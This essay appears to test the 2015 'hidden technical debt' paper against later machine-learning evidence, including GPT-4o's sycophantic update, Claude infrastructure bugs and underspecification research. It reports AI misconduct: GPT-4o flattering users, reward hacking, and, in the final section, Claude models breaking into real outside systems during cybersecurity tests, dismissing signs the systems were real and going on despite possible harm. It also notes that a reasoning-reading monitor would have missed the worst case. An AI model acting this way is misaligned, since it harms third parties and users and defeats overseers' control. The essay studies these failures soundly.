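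Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, asked nine practitioners in two focus groups to judge a list of 34 possible causes of debt. The groups rated 24 as highly relevant, and 14 of those concerned data pre-processing, such as handling missing values or choosing features. The researchers called this the most critical phase. But half of the list was about pre-processing, so that phase was likely to have the most highly rated items. A fairer comparison is the share of items rated highly relevant, which was 14 of 17 for pre-processing and 10 of 17 for the rest. This still favours pre-processing, but less strongly. The list included nothing on deployment or monitoring, so the groups could not rate problems in those phases.

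### Debt that nobody writes down

The main objection to using this research to test the 2015 paper is that programmers can only admit to shortcuts they know about. Sculley and colleagues were mostly concerned with hidden debt between systems. In the earlier example of the doubled click rate, neither team knowingly took a shortcut, so neither had a reason to write "TODO".

Researchers' categories show this limit. OBrien and colleagues based their 23 types of ML debt partly on the 2015 paper, and they found examples of glue code and weak boundaries between components. But feedback loops, undeclared consumers and correction cascades are not among the 23 types. The largest group, "Data Dependency", has 31% of the ML-specific labels. It covers code for processing and storing data, as in "TODO: normalize true states", whereas the 2015 paper used the term for reliance on other teams' signals.

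Some researchers define technical debt in a way that excludes hidden problems. Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems*, reviewed 42 studies of debt from inefficient algorithms. They count an inefficiency as debt only if the developers chose it knowingly, and otherwise call it a performance flaw. This definition fits the comparison to a loan, which people take out knowingly, but it excludes much of what the 2015 paper covered.

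These studies don't test whether teams that take many visible shortcuts also take hidden ones. Supporters of comment counts can reasonably argue that they probably do, but teams with more comments about shortcuts could also have less hidden debt. A careful team may write down every compromise while a careless one writes down nothing, which would make the careful team appear to have more debt. Bhatia and colleagues accept that their study didn't cover debt in data and trained models.

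Studying open-source projects makes the problem worse. Undeclared consumers are usually inside the same company, and a model's public code would not show them. To find that kind of debt, researchers would need access to companies' live systems, where they could ask the 2015 paper's questions of teams that use machine learning and teams that don't.

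## Which warnings apply to large language models and AI safety

Outside researchers rarely get access to companies' live systems, but AI developers have published accounts of some of their own failures. These accounts can show that a problem the 2015 paper warned about still occurs, but not how common it is, because companies choose which failures to write about.

### Depending on someone else's model

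Many companies now build products on an LLM they don't own, which their software uses through the provider's API (a programming interface). In the 2015 paper's terms, the model is an unstable data dependency. Murphy and Underwood wrote in 2025 that nothing guarantees the system named GPT-4o at 16:18 will be the same system at 18:16. In the meantime, the provider may have installed a newly trained model, added safety controls or rewritten the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation), and most customers can't easily tell.

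Murphy and Underwood didn't count such changes, but OpenAI has described one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It withdrew the update within days.

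Sculley and colleagues recommended keeping a frozen copy of an unstable signal, but customers can't copy a model that exists only on the provider's servers. Some providers let customers choose a dated version, which is the nearest equivalent but doesn't protect them from faults in the servers that run it. To be sure of the model's behaviour, customers must keep testing it themselves. Murphy and Underwood compare this to a world where everyone has to analyse the quality of their own food.

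This warning has probably become more important since 2015. The upstream team in the paper's examples usually worked for the same company and could at least warn its colleagues. An LLM provider may have thousands of customers it has never spoken to, and it usually keeps its system prompt secret.

### The flattering update

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

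Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. Each of two changes raises the weight on approval by 0.2 and lowers the weight on quality by the same amount.

| Changes made | Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
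|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Either one | 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Both | 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

A team that tests the changes separately will approve both, and the combined system will then favour flattery. This is entanglement, and OpenAI's account supports the warning about it more clearly than the warning about feedback loops. Users rated ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI trained on the ratings, which is a feedback loop, but OpenAI describes only one round and gives no evidence that the effect grew over several.

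The main fault behind GPT‑4o's sycophancy was that approval is a poor measure of a good answer, even without a feedback loop. OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The 2015 paper's remedies for feedback loops, such as making some choices at random, wouldn't have helped much, because people can like flattery in randomly chosen answers too.

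The ratings may have misled OpenAI a second time. Before release, the company tested the update on a small number of users and judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test probably had the same bias as the training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go with the users' reactions. It later called that decision wrong.

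### Servers, settings and prompts

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's report. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models, in one case for nine days. A hidden compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

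Only the wrong setting is configuration debt in the paper's sense, but all three faults were outside the model. They therefore fit the box diagram well, as did most of the outages in Google's study. Unlike an outage, they left the service running, but some of its answers were bad. According to Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and had a greater effect from 29 August, so it had degraded a small share of answers for more than three weeks before it got worse.

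Anthropic explained that its tests missed the decline because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations, so a change that was safe on one could fail on another. In a comment quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn complained that the company's remedies relied on more model evaluations even though ordinary unit tests seemed to be missing. If he was right, part of the solution was conventional software engineering.

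The paper's advice on configuration fits a later case better. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. A bug made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Engineers also added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep its text short, which made its code worse in combination with other prompt changes.

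Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the new line in the prompt. Anthropic discovered the harm when it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop. This method is the paper's leave-one-feature-out test, applied to sentences instead of input columns. Anthropic then built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and promised to run a broad set of tests on each change. Sculley and colleagues had asked for similar care with settings, although Anthropic doesn't credit them.

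### Monitoring without a right answer

Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey by the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning in which half of the practitioners said they didn't monitor how their live models performed. Murphy and Underwood don't say how many people responded or how many of them worked with LLMs, so the figure is a rough indication for machine learning in general. It still suggests that, almost a decade after the 2015 paper, many teams had not followed one of its main recommendations.

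Negligence may not be the only reason, because some checks are hard to apply to language models. The prediction-bias check compares predictions with outcomes, which suits ad systems because they soon record whether someone clicked. When a chatbot summarises a contract, there is no such outcome to compare the summary with. Murphy and Underwood describe a test in which a model is asked how many legs humans have and the expected answer is "two". A more careful model replies that most people have two but some have one or none, and an automatic check marks this better answer wrong.

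Companies use substitutes, which have their own weaknesses. At a conference in 2025, Brendan Burns of Microsoft said that its Azure cloud service used other LLMs to judge a new model's answers and also counted employees' approving clicks. Few companies have enough employees for that, and the GPT-4o update shows how approval can mislead. Companies can also release a new model to a small share of users first. Murphy and Underwood warn that gathering enough evidence this way can take a long time, because a model's behaviour depends on what its users do. Several live models may also influence one another, which leaves no stable baseline. Such influence is an example of the 2015 paper's hidden feedback loops, and it makes gradual release a less reliable safeguard.

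Action limits are easier to apply to large language models. A cap on how many emails an AI system may send works without anyone judging whether each email is good.

### Which advice matters less

The advice on pruning hand-built features has lost the most relevance. It still suits models that predict clicks or sales from a table of inputs, but an LLM learns from raw text, so engineers have no feature columns to remove.

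Lukas Biewald raised this point in the 2022 Weights & Biases interview, and Sculley replied that the same ideas hold directly for images, audio and text. He mentioned stories about cancer-detection images on which doctors had drawn circles in marker pen. Nobody chose the circles as a feature, but a model can learn to rely on them and then fail on images without them. By this account, the warning about unwanted dependencies still applies, but the remedy is harder to carry out. A team can test every column in a table mechanically, but it has to think of the pen marks before it can test for them.

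Sculley also said the problems "get more acute" as models grow. Developers use more data because they want a model to handle more kinds of situation, and testing has to grow as the system goes from, say, a thousand behaviours to a million. But he wouldn't say the field was in a worse position, because many more people were now working on these problems.

He gave this opinion in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Later counts of code comments can't test it, because they miss hidden problems.

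### Equal scores, different behaviour

Teams usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on examples kept out of training. Sculley called this a reasonable place to start but said teams shouldn't stop there, because live data rarely matches the historical data exactly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020), which he co-wrote, had already investigated the problem. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the held-out examples but differ in other ways, so that something arbitrary determines which one a team gets.

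In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

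The spread between models is much smaller than the 56-point fall that affected them all, so the team's first problem is arguably pixelated images, whichever seed it used. But the standard test score doesn't predict which models will handle those images best, so a team can't use it to choose among them. Routine retraining could also replace a better model with a worse one even though nobody has changed the data, settings or code, whereas entanglement begins with a deliberate change.

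This maintenance problem becomes a safety problem when models are used in medicine. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) described similar tests on medical models. They found that the seed affected how well models detected eye disease in images from an unfamiliar type of camera, and how accurately they recognised skin conditions in patients with different skin types. These were research models, so no patient was harmed, but a hospital relying on the usual test would not have found the problem. D'Amour and Heller recommended stress tests for the conditions a model will meet in use, and acknowledged that a team would have to keep revising them.

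Later researchers found the same problem in the training of LLMs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score an LLM's answers. Its 25 reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data but disagreed on new data, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. In one method, an LLM writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The chosen answers suited the reward model used to select them, and other reward models disagreed more about them. Combining several reward models reduced but didn't eliminate reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

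The effect of scale is less clear. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' never did. This is some reason to expect less arbitrary variation in large models. But the agreement was weaker for rare words and for words that carry most of the meaning, and similar predictions on average don't guarantee similar behaviour in unusual situations.

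Overall scores can also hide differences. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) criticises earlier research for measuring how the seed changes total accuracy but not individual cases. For example, two models that each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right could still disagree on 20 of them if their mistakes are on different questions.

Sculley's contribution to research on underspecification is a stronger link to AI safety than direct citations of his earlier work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, cites the 2014 workshop version of the technical debt paper only in passing, as earlier work on feedback loops in ad placement, in a discussion of reward hacking. Murphy and Underwood discuss much of the same material as the 2015 paper without mentioning it, even though Underwood had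 written a book with Sculley.

### A wrong setting and what the models did next

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test systems connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed.

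The 2015 paper's categories describe this fault well. Someone misconfigured a setting where two organisations' systems connected, and nobody was monitoring closely enough to notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) said that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have helped. At the time, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct doesn't match what people intend.

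Anthropic changed its view in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their task when this could cause harm. In the most serious case, investigators replayed parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

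Anthropic doesn't present the incidents as technical debt, so applying the paper's categories to them is an interpretation. The categories cover the open connection but not the models' conduct. Anthropic believes that properly isolated systems would have prevented all four incidents, so a defender of the debt idea could argue that the open connection was the real cause. But the connection doesn't explain why models behave differently in the same conditions. In a simulated version of one test, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

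Underspecification helps explain why Anthropic was surprised. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its earlier tests were of little help in predicting what the models would do in one. Underspecification doesn't explain why the models reasoned as they did, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

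The incidents also complicate the paper's advice on monitoring. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in later trials. But another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because it classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning. The prediction-bias check avoids this weakness because it doesn't use a model's explanation.
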